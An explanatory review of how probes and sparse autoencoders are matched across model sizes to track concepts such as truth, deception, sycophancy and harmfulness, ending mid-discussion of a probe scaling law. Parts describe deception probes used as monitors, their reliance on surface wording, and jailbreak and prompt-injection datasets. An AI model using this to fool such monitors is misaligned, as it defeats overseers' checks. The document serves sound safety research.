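# Using matched interpretability tools to track how concepts change with model size

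## Model families, probes and sparse dictionaries

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers usually release these models in families, whose members share a name, a tokenizer (the program that splits text into pieces, called tokens) and most of a training recipe. The members differ mainly in their number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordered by parameter count, they form a size ladder. Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 billion parameters (written 0.5B) to 72 billion.

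A size ladder lets researchers ask at what size a property begins. For outward behaviour, they can test each model's answers. With interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, they can also ask at what size a model's internal states start to distinguish true statements from false ones, harmful requests from harmless ones, or tests from ordinary use. This matters to safety teams because they monitor deployed models with classifiers that run on those internal states and need little compute, and each new model needs a new classifier.

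Researchers usually fit the same kind of tool to each size of model in a family and compare the results. Most studies use either probes, which need labelled examples, or sparse autoencoders, which do not. Both tools have settings, and if these differ between two sizes, their effect can be mistaken for a difference between the models.

### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors at this and earlier token positions and adds it on:

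h(ℓ+1, t) = h(ℓ, t) + update(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the vector at layer ℓ and token position t, and d is the model's hidden size. The running sum is called the residual stream. Activations are any numbers that a network computes while processing a text, unlike its parameters, which don't change between texts.

Separately trained models do not share coordinates. The 37th number in one model's residual stream has no special relation to the 37th in another's, and the two streams may have different widths. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models built for research, with hidden sizes from 512 to 5,120. A researcher therefore cannot simply reuse a direction from the small model in the large one, and has to either refit the tool at each size or learn a mapping between the models.

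Comparing layers across models also requires a common scale. Pythia-410M has 24 layers and Pythia-1B, though larger, has 16, so layer 12 is halfway through the 410M model but three quarters of the way through the 1B. By convention, researchers commonly divide the layer's number by the number of layers and compare models at equal relative depth, though two models may not do the same processing at the same relative depth.

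### Probes and how to score them

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from the model's activations. To train a probe for whether a statement is false, for example, a researcher runs many true and false statements through the model, records the residual stream at one layer and one token, and fits the classifier to the recorded vectors.

Logistic regression is the commonest choice. It computes

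p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and treats p as the probability that the label y is 1. Fitting means choosing the weights w and the offset b to minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], usually with a penalty λ‖w‖² that keeps the weights small. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, use a probe of this type on the last token of the prompt.

The mean-difference direction is simpler still:

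v = (average h over positive examples) − (average h over negative examples), with score s = v·h.

A difference-of-means direction has no penalty to tune, so there is one less setting that could differ between model sizes. But it ignores how the coordinates vary together, so a large irrelevant variation can hide a small relevant one. It also picks up any other difference between the two groups of examples. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction that marks when a model gives in to a user who objects to a correct answer. They took the difference within each question and then averaged over questions, because a direction fitted on the pooled data might have separated easy questions from hard ones.

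Most studies score probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. For example, a probe meant to give false statements higher scores might give three false statements 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three true ones 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5. The false statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.3 against 1.0), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change it, which is convenient when activations in two models differ greatly in magnitude.

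Near the top of the AUROC scale, large improvements can look small. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the share of pairs that the probe gets wrong. Wu and Wei therefore use probe error, 1 − AUROC, which is about 0.11 in the earlier example.

Probes must be scored on examples that were not used to fit them, especially when comparing models of different sizes. In d dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 points, unless the points are specially arranged. A probe on Pythia-12B (d = 5,120) could therefore perfectly classify 2,000 training examples with random labels, while a probe on Pythia-70M (d = 512) almost certainly could not. If the probes were scored on their training data, the larger model would score higher even if neither model represented the concept.

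### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what its labels ask for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from unlabelled activations and learns a large dictionary of directions, such that a few of them at a time suffice to rebuild any one vector. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give a version with two steps:

z = TopK(E(h − b)) and ĥ = Dz + b.

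The encoder matrix E turns the d numbers of h into n numbers, with n usually much larger than d. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, which leaves a sparse code z. The decoder matrix D then rebuilds the activation as ĥ. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖². An older design replaces TopK with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and adds a penalty λ‖z‖₁ to the loss to push most entries of z to zero.

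Each of the n entries is a latent, which has an activation on every token and a direction in the model's residual stream, given by its column of D. The number n is the dictionary width, and n divided by d is the expansion factor. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The researcher sets L0 directly as k with TopK, but with the penalty version it depends on λ and has to be measured afterwards. The dictionary width can overstate the number of latents in use, because some stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% died in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents.

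Latents are unlabelled, so researchers have to work out which ones correspond to a concept of interest. One way is to fit a separate logistic regression on each latent and keep the best, as Gao and colleagues did for 61 binary classification tasks. Comparing the dictionaries of two models is harder. Post-hoc matching pairs up latents from separately trained dictionaries. It needs a same-model baseline, because even two SAEs trained on one model from different random seeds do not learn all the same latents. A crosscoder avoids the pairing because it is a single sparse dictionary trained on the activations of two or more models, or layers, at once.

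### Present, readable, used

A good probe score may seem to show that a model "knows" something. Three separate claims can hide in that word.

The weakest claim is that the activations contain the information. The lowest layer's vectors, taken together across all token positions, determine the text, so in a model of any size they contain, in principle, anything a clever reader could work out from the prompt. Finding that the information is present therefore hardly distinguishes a 0.5B model from a 72B one.

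A concept is linearly readable if a single weighted sum of the activations separates the cases where it holds from those where it doesn't. This is a stronger claim than that the activations contain the information. Suppose a model has one direction for "the text is in French" and another for "the text is a question". The activations then determine whether exactly one of the two holds, but no straight line in the plane of those directions separates the yes cases from the no cases. A linear probe would do badly at this task, while a more flexible classifier would do well. When a linear probe improves with model size, the larger model may have computed something new, or it may have put information that smaller models also contain into a linearly readable form.

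A probe can also score well by relying on vocabulary. Wu and Wei report that the wording alone reveals the label in many public safety datasets. Their own data consist of minimal pairs, which differ only in the part of the text that determines the label. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the false version ends with "United States Marine Corps" instead.

Researchers cannot tell from reading activations whether the model uses the information, because that is a causal question, so they intervene. In ablation, they remove a direction by replacing every activation h with h − (u·h)u, where u is the unit vector along that direction, and check whether behaviour changes. Aamir and Bin Adil found that a direction can be readable even when removing it has no detectable effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, their direction for giving in to the user reached an AUROC of 0.710, above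 their preset threshold of 0.70, but removing it changed the rate at which the model dropped correct answers by only +1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to +4.8). In Qwen2.5-7B, where the direction scored 0.778, the same operation lowered the rate by 4.8 points. The Llama result does not prove that the model ignores the information, because the interval allows for a small reduction and the model may carry the same information along other directions that were not ablated.

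A failed probe is also ambiguous. The concept may be absent, it may be present in a form that no linear probe can detect, or the researcher's code may be faulty. A positive control checks for faulty code. Aamir and Bin Adil used the same procedure to detect whether the conversation contained an objection from the user, which should be easy, and scored 1.000 in all eight of their models.

### "Appears" and "sharpens"

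Claims about size also come in two kinds. A concept *appears* at a given size if that is where its reading crosses a threshold the researchers fixed in advance. It *sharpens* if probe error keeps falling as models grow, or if a probe generalises more widely, for example when a probe fitted on statements about cities starts to work on statements about chemistry. A concept can sharpen across a whole range of model sizes without appearing at any of them if its reading is already above the threshold in the smallest model.

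The model size at which a concept first appears depends on the detection threshold. Aamir and Bin Adil required an AUROC of at least 0.70 and a score more than two standard deviations above the procedure's average on shuffled labels. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.617 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.778, so the direction appears at 7B. With a threshold of 0.60, the 3B model would have met the AUROC requirement. Fixing the threshold in advance stops researchers from changing it to suit the results, though it doesn't show that 0.70 is the right value. There is also no Qwen2.5 model between 3B and 7B, so the crossing could lie anywhere in that range.

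### What has to match

A difference in readings counts as a difference between models only if the tools match on the following points. The last three apply only to sparse dictionaries.

| Setting | How a mismatch can look like an effect of size |
|---|---|
| Examples | Easier texts at one size raise the score there |
| Labels | A probe with fewer or noisier labels stays further from the best score it could reach |
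| Token position | A later token has more of the text behind it, and a chat template changes which token comes last |
| Rule for choosing the layer | A search over more layers has more chances of a lucky maximum |
| Fitting procedure | One penalty strength can bind tightly in one model and loosely in another |
| Sparsity (L0) | More active latents rebuild activations better in any model |
| Dictionary width | Wider dictionaries have more specific latents |
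| Dictionary training tokens | A dictionary that stopped training early has worse latents |

Some of these cannot be equal at the same time, such as dictionary width and expansion factor. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has an expansion factor of 32 on Pythia-70M but only 3.2 on Pythia-12B. Keeping the factor at 32 would take 163,840 latents on the larger model, ten times as many. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows roughly as n^0.6 on the small model GPT-2, where n is the number of latents, so a tenfold wider dictionary would need about four times as many tokens. Training both dictionaries on the same number of tokens would therefore leave the wider one further from convergence.

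Dictionaries with equal width and sparsity also differ in quality across model sizes. Gao and colleagues found that, with k held at 32, larger models in OpenAI's GPT-4 series needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. A researcher can match the settings and accept a worse dictionary on the large model, or match the error and accept different settings. Either choice affects the comparison, so a finding is more credible if it holds under both.

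Labelled probes have a similar problem. Wu and Wei estimate that a probe on true and false statements, using every layer and token, needs 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to the best error it can reach on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, and 240 on the largest. By their formula, 500 labels would get the small model's probe about 6% of the way and the large model's about 68%. A study that matched its probes by using 500 labels at each size could therefore report that a concept appears with scale when the small model's probe mainly had too few labels.

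Researchers can compare models at the same relative depth or at the best layer of each model. A fixed relative depth may miss the layer where one of the models represents the concept. A search for the best layer has 6 candidates in Pythia-70M and 36 in Pythia-12B, which favours the larger model unless researchers pick the layer on one set of examples and score it on another.

Every model can get the same examples if the label describes the text, but if it describes what the model does, each model produces its own set, and the sets may not match. Aamir and Bin Adil started every model on the same 568 trivia questions. Because a model can only abandon a correct answer if it gave one, they kept only the questions each model got right. Qwen2.5-7B got 345 right by the final grading. A weaker model keeps fewer questions, and probably easier ones.

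### How clean real size ladders are

The models themselves also have to be comparable, and families differ a great deal in this respect.

| Family | Sizes | Training tokens | Relation between the sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Eight, 70M to 12B | About 300 billion for each | Separate runs on the same data in the same order |
| Qwen2.5 | Seven, 0.5B to 72B | One dataset of 18 trillion | Separate pretraining runs |
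| Llama 3.1 and 3.2, text models up to 8B | 1B, 3B, 8B | Up to 9 trillion for the 1B and 3B | The 1B and 3B descend from the 8B |
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 6, 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion | The 1B to 27B each learned from a teacher model |

Pythia comes closest to a controlled experiment. Biderman and colleagues trained all eight sizes on the Pile, a public collection of English text, with the same batch size, and saved 154 checkpoints of each model. They prioritized consistency over each model's performance. They also trained a second copy of the suite on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. The models still differ in learning rate, which falls from 10 × 10⁻⁴ at 70M to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ at 12B, and depth does not increase steadily with size. Because every model is trained on the same number of tokens, the 12B gets about 25 tokens per parameter and the 70M more than 4,000. Only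 19 million of the 70M model's parameters lie outside the tables that convert between tokens and vectors, and Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving those tables out of the count for most analyses.

Qwen2.5 is much closer to the models people use. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) describes one dataset and one vocabulary for the series, with learning rate and batch size chosen for each model size. It mentions no pruning or distillation from one size to another during pretraining, and Aamir and Bin Adil treat the models as separately pretrained. The report gives the size of the dataset but not the number of tokens used to train each model, which may differ. In the previous generation, the 0.5B model was trained on 12 trillion tokens and the other dense models on about 7 trillion, according to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024). Depth is irregular here too, with 36 layers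 in the 3B model and 28 in the 7B.

The small Llama models have a different origin. According to Meta's release announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company made the 1B and 3B by structured pruning of Llama 3.1 8B, cutting out parts of the network in a single step. It then used distillation to recover lost performance, training the small models to reproduce the predictions of the 8B and 70B. The pruning left traces in the weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared how hidden units line up between models and identified which layers of the 8B each layer of the 1B and 3B came from.

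Gemma 3, from Google DeepMind, is of particular interest because the company has published ready-made SAEs for its sizes under the name Gemma Scope 2. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that the 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B all trained with distillation. Ordinary pretraining rewards a model for predicting the one token that actually comes next. In distillation, as the report *Gemma 2* (2024) sets it out, the student minimises

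−Σ P_T(x | context) log P_S(x | context),

where P_T and P_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for each possible next token x. Gemma 3 applies this to a sample of 256 tokens at each position. The student thus learns, for every word of the text, which alternatives a stronger model found plausible.

Among these models, training data increases with size from 1B upward, and the 27B trained on seven times as many tokens as the 1B. The 270M is an exception because it trained on 6 trillion tokens, three times the 1B's total, according to the model card for Google's *gemma-3-270m*. The 4B also differs from the 1B in accepting images and in having a context length (the amount of text a model can take in at a time) of 128,000 tokens rather than 32,000. Size is therefore only one possible explanation if a concept appears at 4B.

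Shared parentage reduces the number of independent observations in a comparison. A direction found in five separately pretrained Qwen2.5 models is evidence from five training runs, whereas one found in the 1B, 3B and 8B Llamas may have arisen once, in the 8B, and been passed down. Shared parentage also inflates similarity. Latents from the 1B and the 8B may match because the 1B started from the 8B's weights, so the match is weak evidence that models of different sizes learn the same concepts independently.

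Llama-3.2-1B was pruned from a model eight times larger, which makes it harder to tell at what size a concept first appears. A concept readable in the 1B model may be there because the larger model learned it, so comparing models by size can place its first appearance at too small a size. If a concept is missing, pruning may have removed it and later training failed to restore it, even though a model of that size could have learned it.

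Distillation without pruning is a milder case. Zhu and colleagues define two models as independent if they began from separate random weights, even if one learned from the other's outputs. Such a student doesn't inherit its teacher's coordinates, so matching latents are less likely to be an artifact of shared weights. But because the student learned from a stronger model, a distilled 1B model may represent distinctions that a 1B model trained on plain text would not.

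Pythia offers the cleanest comparison across model sizes, but it is of limited use for studying the concepts that matter most to safety because its models are only pretrained. They lack the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that refuses requests or backs down under pressure. Studies of those behaviours have to use the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

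## Early size comparisons with probes: neurons, truth and deception

Three 2023 studies each fitted the same probes to language models of several sizes. They used Pythia and Llama-2, which are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Researchers still use the studies' methods, though, and still run into the same problems.

### How many neurons a feature needs

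*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) compared seven Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B parameters, by probing neurons instead of the residual stream. Each transformer layer contains a block, the MLP, that computes many weighted sums from the residual stream and passes each one through a nonlinear function. Each result is the activation of one neuron. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, a single neuron is more likely to have a meaning of its own than a single coordinate of the residual stream. Pythia-70M has 12,288 neurons and Pythia-6.9B has 524,288.

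Their tool was the k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that may use at most k neurons. Nobody can try every possible set of k neurons, so they trained a probe on 256 promising ones, kept those with the largest weights, retrained, and repeated this until one neuron was left. If the score holds up down to k = 1, a single neuron carries the feature. If it drops along the way, the feature is spread over several. They did this for more than 100 yes/no features, such as whether a text is in French or whether a named person is an athlete, and scored the probes by

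F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of flagged examples that have the feature, and recall is the share of examples with the feature that the probe flags.

On average, larger models used fewer neurons per feature, but this varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people were represented by fewer neurons as models grew. The number hardly changed for parts of speech and compound words such as "social security". For some of the simplest features of the text, the smallest models seemed to use the fewest neurons.

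Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations. Models may learn features in order of usefulness, so that even a model with 70M parameters has the common ones, while rarer ones get a neuron only in larger models. Features may also split. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A one-neuron probe for "all capitals" would then score worse on the larger model, even though that model distinguishes more kinds of capitals. This makes it harder to compare sizes, because a label that suits the small model may be too coarse for the large one.

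The comparison also gave the larger models an advantage, because the researchers reported each model's best score on the test data over all layers, and the larger models mostly have more layers. This advantage would not easily explain why some kinds of feature changed and others did not.

A single neuron also matters less in a large model. Fixing one French-specific neuron at zero raised prediction loss on French text by 8% in the 70M model, while removing one neuron raised it by only 0.2% in the 6.9B model.

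### Space and time

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, moved from yes/no features to quantities. They fed the names of places, historical figures and works of art, as well as news headlines, into three Llama-2 models and six Pythia models. They then fitted a linear probe to the residual stream at the last token to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. Their main score was

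R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

They worried that a probe could score well even if the model had no map. If a model has only one direction for each country, a latitude probe can add up those directions, each weighted by the country's latitude, so the geography would be in the probe. To check, they left whole countries, states or decades out of the training data and measured the proximity error. For a given item, this is the share of items whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is. Random guessing gives 0.5. Each cell below lists Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B in that order.

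| Dataset | R² | Proximity error, block included in training | Proximity error, block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881, 0.896, 0.911 | 0.071, 0.068, 0.071 | 0.170, 0.156, 0.164 |
| US places | 0.799, 0.825, 0.864 | 0.144, 0.144, 0.121 | 0.192, 0.189, 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.219, 0.237, 0.359 | 0.331, 0.319, 0.262 | 0.473, 0.470, 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.785, 0.804, 0.835 | 0.129, 0.121, 0.115 | 0.133, 0.126, 0.119 |
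| Songs, films and books | 0.788, 0.806, 0.885 | 0.147, 0.141, 0.105 | 0.158, 0.152, 0.122 |
| News headlines | 0.564, 0.645, 0.746 | 0.258, 0.223, 0.182 | 0.264, 0.235, 0.200 |

R² rises with model size on all six datasets. For dates, the error on left-out blocks also falls. For places, the error on left-out US states barely changes between 7B and 70B, and the error on left-out countries shows no steady trend. So the evidence that larger Llama-2 models have more accurate representations is stronger for time than for places.

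Factors other than size also affected how well the probes did. Llama-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B have nearly the same number of parameters and the same hidden size, 4,096, but the probes did much better on Llama. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the difference comes from the training data, since Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. Comparing small Pythia models with large Llama models would therefore make part of this gap look like an effect of size.

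*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses the same data with a probe built to detect curves and surfaces rather than straight axes. It reports both curves and surfaces in Llama-2-7B, the only size it covers, so it is still unknown whether their shape changes as models grow.

### A truth direction in Llama-2

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for a "falsehood" neuron but found none. Their probes for false statements improved as they used more neurons, up to about 1,024, where accuracy reached 90%. They suspected that even these probes were detecting unexpected words. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked instead for a direction in the residual stream. They generated simple statements from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "x is larger than y", and ran them through Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B.

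They began with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most without using labels. In the 7B model, statements comparing two numbers clustered by surface traits, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions. Both kinds separated along a common direction only in the 70B model.

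These plots show only the largest sources of variation, so a truth direction could exist in the 7B model and be too faint to appear. A similar progression occurs across the layers of the 13B model. Statements about cities and their negations separate in opposite directions in early layers, at right angles in later ones, and along a shared direction later still. A difference between an early layer of one model and a later layer of another could therefore be mistaken for an effect of size.

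Marks and Tegmark also ran a more informative transfer test, in which they trained a probe on one dataset and scored it on others with a different topic or sentence structure. High accuracy on a single dataset shows only that some direction separates its true statements from its false ones. A model could have one direction for statements about cities and an unrelated one for Spanish vocabulary. Separate probes would score perfectly on both, but a probe trained on cities would fail on Spanish. Good transfer means the same direction works for both, so the test measures how abstract the representation is.

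Probes transferred better in the larger models. In both the 13B and 70B models, a probe trained only on number comparisons was more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. A further check tested whether the probe was detecting likely text rather than true text. In negated statements, likely text can be false. For example, the 70B model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of negated statements, so plausibility alone cannot account for the truth direction.

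Mean-difference probes transferred worse than logistic regression probes in the 7B model and about as well in the larger ones, so using only mean-difference probes would have shown a bigger improvement with size.

In the causal experiment, which covered the 13B and 70B, the method changed even the sign of the trend. Marks and Tegmark added each direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "true". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treated the false statement like a real true one. For directions fitted on the cities data, the results were:

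| Fitting method | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.58 |

The truth direction seems to gain influence as the model grows when it is found with logistic regression, but to lose some when it is found with mean differences. Both comparisons used the same models and training statements.

### Deception probes on Qwen2.5

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, applied the method to text the models wrote themselves. They used Qwen2.5 at 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B, plus 1.5B and 7B models that DeepSeek had distilled to reason at length before answering. They took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, cut each down to one right and one wrong option, and had every model write a persuasive argument for each option. An argument for the wrong option counted as deceptive. At each layer, they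 fitted a separate logistic regression to the residual stream at the argument's last token.

The probes did no better than chance at 1.5B parameters, reached 70 to 80% accuracy at 7B and 14B, and exceeded 90% on the distilled 7B model. They were most accurate about two thirds of the way through the layers. The two 7B models differ by at least ten points, so further training can matter as much here as doubling the model's size.

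Boxo and colleagues also counted how many directions carried information about deception, using iterative nullspace projection:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the activations and take the direction of its weight vector.
2. Remove that direction from every activation, as in ablation.
3. Fit a new classifier to what is left and record its accuracy.
4. Repeat until accuracy falls to chance, and count the rounds.

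The count was about 20 for Qwen 3B and nearly 100 for Qwen 14B and the distilled 7B. The procedure can return a high count even when there is only one difference to find, so these results don't necessarily show that larger models have a richer concept of deception.

Suppose that deceptive and honest activations differ on average by 2 along each of two coordinates, and that random scatter has a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 4 along the second. Logistic regression gives more weight to the less noisy coordinate, so its direction is proportional to (4, 1). If the scatter follows a normal distribution, this probe is right about 87% of the time. Removing its direction leaves the perpendicular direction (−1, 4), along which the two groups still differ on average by about 1.5. A second probe is right about 65% of the time, so the count is two. Removing the mean-difference direction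 (1, 1) instead would leave no average difference between the groups, so the count would be one.

This holds in any number of dimensions. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues that if two classes have the same average activation, the best linear predictor does not depend on the activation. So for a yes/no label, removing the single direction of the true mean difference erases everything a linear probe could use. A count of 100 means that the procedure removed 100 directions that each missed part of that difference.

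How much each round misses depends on the width of the residual stream. A wider stream has more coordinates with different amounts of noise, and estimating a direction in it accurately takes more examples. The stream is 5,120 numbers wide in Qwen2.5-14B and 2,048 in the 3B, a ratio of 2.5. The counts differ by a factor of nearly five, so a simple proportional effect of width does not explain the whole gap. But the small models' probes also started closer to chance and had less accuracy to lose. The counts alone therefore don't show that larger models represent deception in more ways. A fairer comparison would first reduce every model's activations to the same number of principal components, then run the same procedure on a control label that should be equally easy to predict at every size.

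Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, counted directions by their effect on behaviour instead. They asked Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple factual statements. An optimiser searched for sets of one to five perpendicular directions that would flip correct answers when removed or added, while leaving unrelated output almost unchanged. With a single direction, at least 98.6% of answers flipped in each of the five models. With random mixtures of five directions, the rate was 100% in Qwen 7B and 14B but fell to 65.3% in Qwen 3B. In the Gemma models, it was 97.3% at 9B and 27.1% at 2B.

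This is better evidence that larger models have more directions that matter, because it concerns how the model uses them. Width could still explain the result, since a wider residual stream gives the optimiser more perpendicular directions to choose from. The search is also noisy. For example, Qwen 3B's rate was 45.1% with two directions and 78.9% with four.

### When the model writes its own test

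The accuracy figures in *Caught in the Act* have a different problem because each model wrote its own arguments, so the text changed along with the model. Boxo and colleagues report that only 66.5% of the responses from Qwen 1.5B passed as deceptive, compared with 79.2% from Qwen 14B. The small model often failed to argue for the option it was given or brought in the other option.

Mislabelled arguments could produce some of the trend by themselves. If all the failed arguments had stayed in the data with the label "deceptive", and half the examples were honest, a perfect detector would agree with the labels 83% of the time at 1.5B and 90% at 14B. That gap of 6 or 7 points would appear even with no difference in what the models represent, but it is far too small to explain why the probe was at chance on the 1.5B model. The researchers also used another model to filter out arguments that ignored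 the instructions, though filtering can leave each model with a different set of questions.

A more serious problem is that the prompt doesn't indicate which option is correct. It uses the same words to request an argument for a given option, whether that option is right or wrong. If a model can't identify the correct answer, neither it nor a probe on its activations can distinguish the two cases. The probe may therefore have performed at chance at 1.5B because the model couldn't identify the correct answers, rather than because it lacks a representation of deception. Boxo and colleagues also caution that requesting incorrect arguments may not capture true deception.

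Researchers could separate the two effects by running each model on every other model's arguments. Differences in probe accuracy between models given the same arguments would come from their activations, while differences for one model across arguments from different models would come from the text.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) held the text fixed across model sizes. Their dataset has about 65,000 examples written by other models, including GPT-4o. Each example contains background facts, a user's question, a truthful reply and a deceptive reply that contradicts the background. The detector was a logistic regression on middle-layer activations at the last token. Its AUROC on Llama models was 0.981 at 1B, 0.989 at 3B, 0.993 at 8B and 0.995 at 70B.

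The deception probe's chance-level result on a 1.5B model is compatible with the lie detector's score of 0.981 on a 1B model. To spot a lie in the lie detector's dataset, a model only needs to compare the reply with facts given a few lines earlier, without outside knowledge. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the detector also relies partly on the wording of the replies, which is available to a model of any size.

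The smallest model's AUROC is already within 0.019 of 1, so the series cannot show at what size the ability begins. The 1B model may also have inherited the ability from the 8B model that Meta pruned to make it. Expressed as probe error, the quantity to which Wu and Wei fit a power law, the same four results fall from 0.019 to 0.005, nearly a fourfold drop. With only one number per size on one dataset, it is hard to judge whether that drop is a real trend.

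## How probe error falls with model size and labels

Wu and Wei looked for such a trend on a much larger scale, training probes on 20 models from five families with six datasets and ten label counts. They found that probe error falls steadily as models grow, and that probes on larger models need fewer labels to get close to their best score.

### Why public datasets hide the trend

A trend with model size can appear only if probe error has room to fall. Wu and Wei tried 26 public datasets on safety and found little room. On 14 of them, they could also score a classifier that uses only which words and two-word phrases a text contains. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00, so vocabulary alone carried much of the information about the label. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 on half of the 14 after training on only 32 labels. All 14 were also too small to train on 100,000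 labels, and on some public datasets the probe was still improving when the labels ran out.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) also found probe accuracy close to its maximum in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in seven models, from Gemma-3-4B to Qwen2.5-72B, and every accuracy was above 98%. A simple word-counting classifier mostly exceeded 95%. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", for example. In the three models tested this way, the probes still classed most of the innocent versions as harmful.

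Scores on harmful prompts from unfamiliar datasets were far lower and followed no common size trend. For probes trained on one set of forbidden questions, accuracy on the AdvBench collection fell from 15.2% in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.4% in Llama-3.1-70B, but rose from 1.5% in Qwen2.5-7B to 6.9% in Qwen2.5-72B. In a size comparison on such data, scores would be either near the maximum at every size or low and scattered, whatever the models represented.

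### Six datasets and two probes

Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets of minimal pairs, each with up to a million training labels and a separate test set of 36,000 examples.

| Dataset | What the two examples share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The subject and the relation | The answer, which is true or false |
| Sycophancy | The user's phrasing and the assistant's agreement | Whether the user's claim is true |
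| Policy violation | A piece of content | The policy clause shown with it |
| General harm | Much of the wording of a request | The words that make it harmful |
| Jailbreak | Text or an encoding meant to get past a model's safeguards, and a refusal | The request inside |
| Prompt injection | An email, web page or tool output, and a refusal | The request planted in it |

The facts in the truth dataset come from Wikidata5M, a public database, and cover 37 relations such as birthplace and political party. No relation appears in both the training set and the test set, so the probe is tested on marriages, for example, without having been trained on any. The test error therefore includes any failure to generalise from one kind of fact to another, as in Marks and Tegmark's transfer test.

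All six labels describe the text, so every model reads identical examples, unlike in the deception study.

Some surface clues to the labels remain in the data. Claude wrote the general harm pairs, and a running tally flagged words that appeared mostly on one side so that later pairs could use them on the other. After a round of corrections, "never" still appeared only on the harmful side in 7,377 more pairs than it appeared only on the harmless side, out of about 520,000. The truth test set includes questions about given names, where spelling helps, as in "the given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi." A classifier that sees only the text reaches an AUROC of 0.85 on these questions. Wu and Wei kept these examples and ran no control tasks with arbitrary labels, which would have shown how much a probe can learn from word identity alone. The clues are the same for every model, so they are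 more likely to raise all the scores than to produce a size trend, though wider activations may make spelling easier to detect.

They trained two kinds of probe on each model:

- The last-token probe is a logistic regression on one layer's residual stream at the last token. For most models, it could use any of five relative depths between 0.4 and 1.0 and any of eight penalty strengths. Wu and Wei chose both anew for each training run, so that no single setting could favour one size.
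- The all-layer probe follows a design from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It reads every layer and computes a score at every token, smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens and takes the highest. On Qwen2.5-7B it has 100,352 weights, against 3,584 for the last-token probe.

The main results cover base models, which have been pretrained but not trained as assistants. These models include all seven sizes of Qwen2.5 and 13 models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma-4, Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 families. The number of labels ranges from 32 to a million in roughly threefold steps, and each result averages three runs with different training examples.

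### The size law

With a million labels, the all-layer probe's error on true and false statements fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest. Wu and Wei plotted the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of model size, and the seven points lay close to a straight line:

log E = log A − α log N, which is the same as E(N) = A N^(−α).

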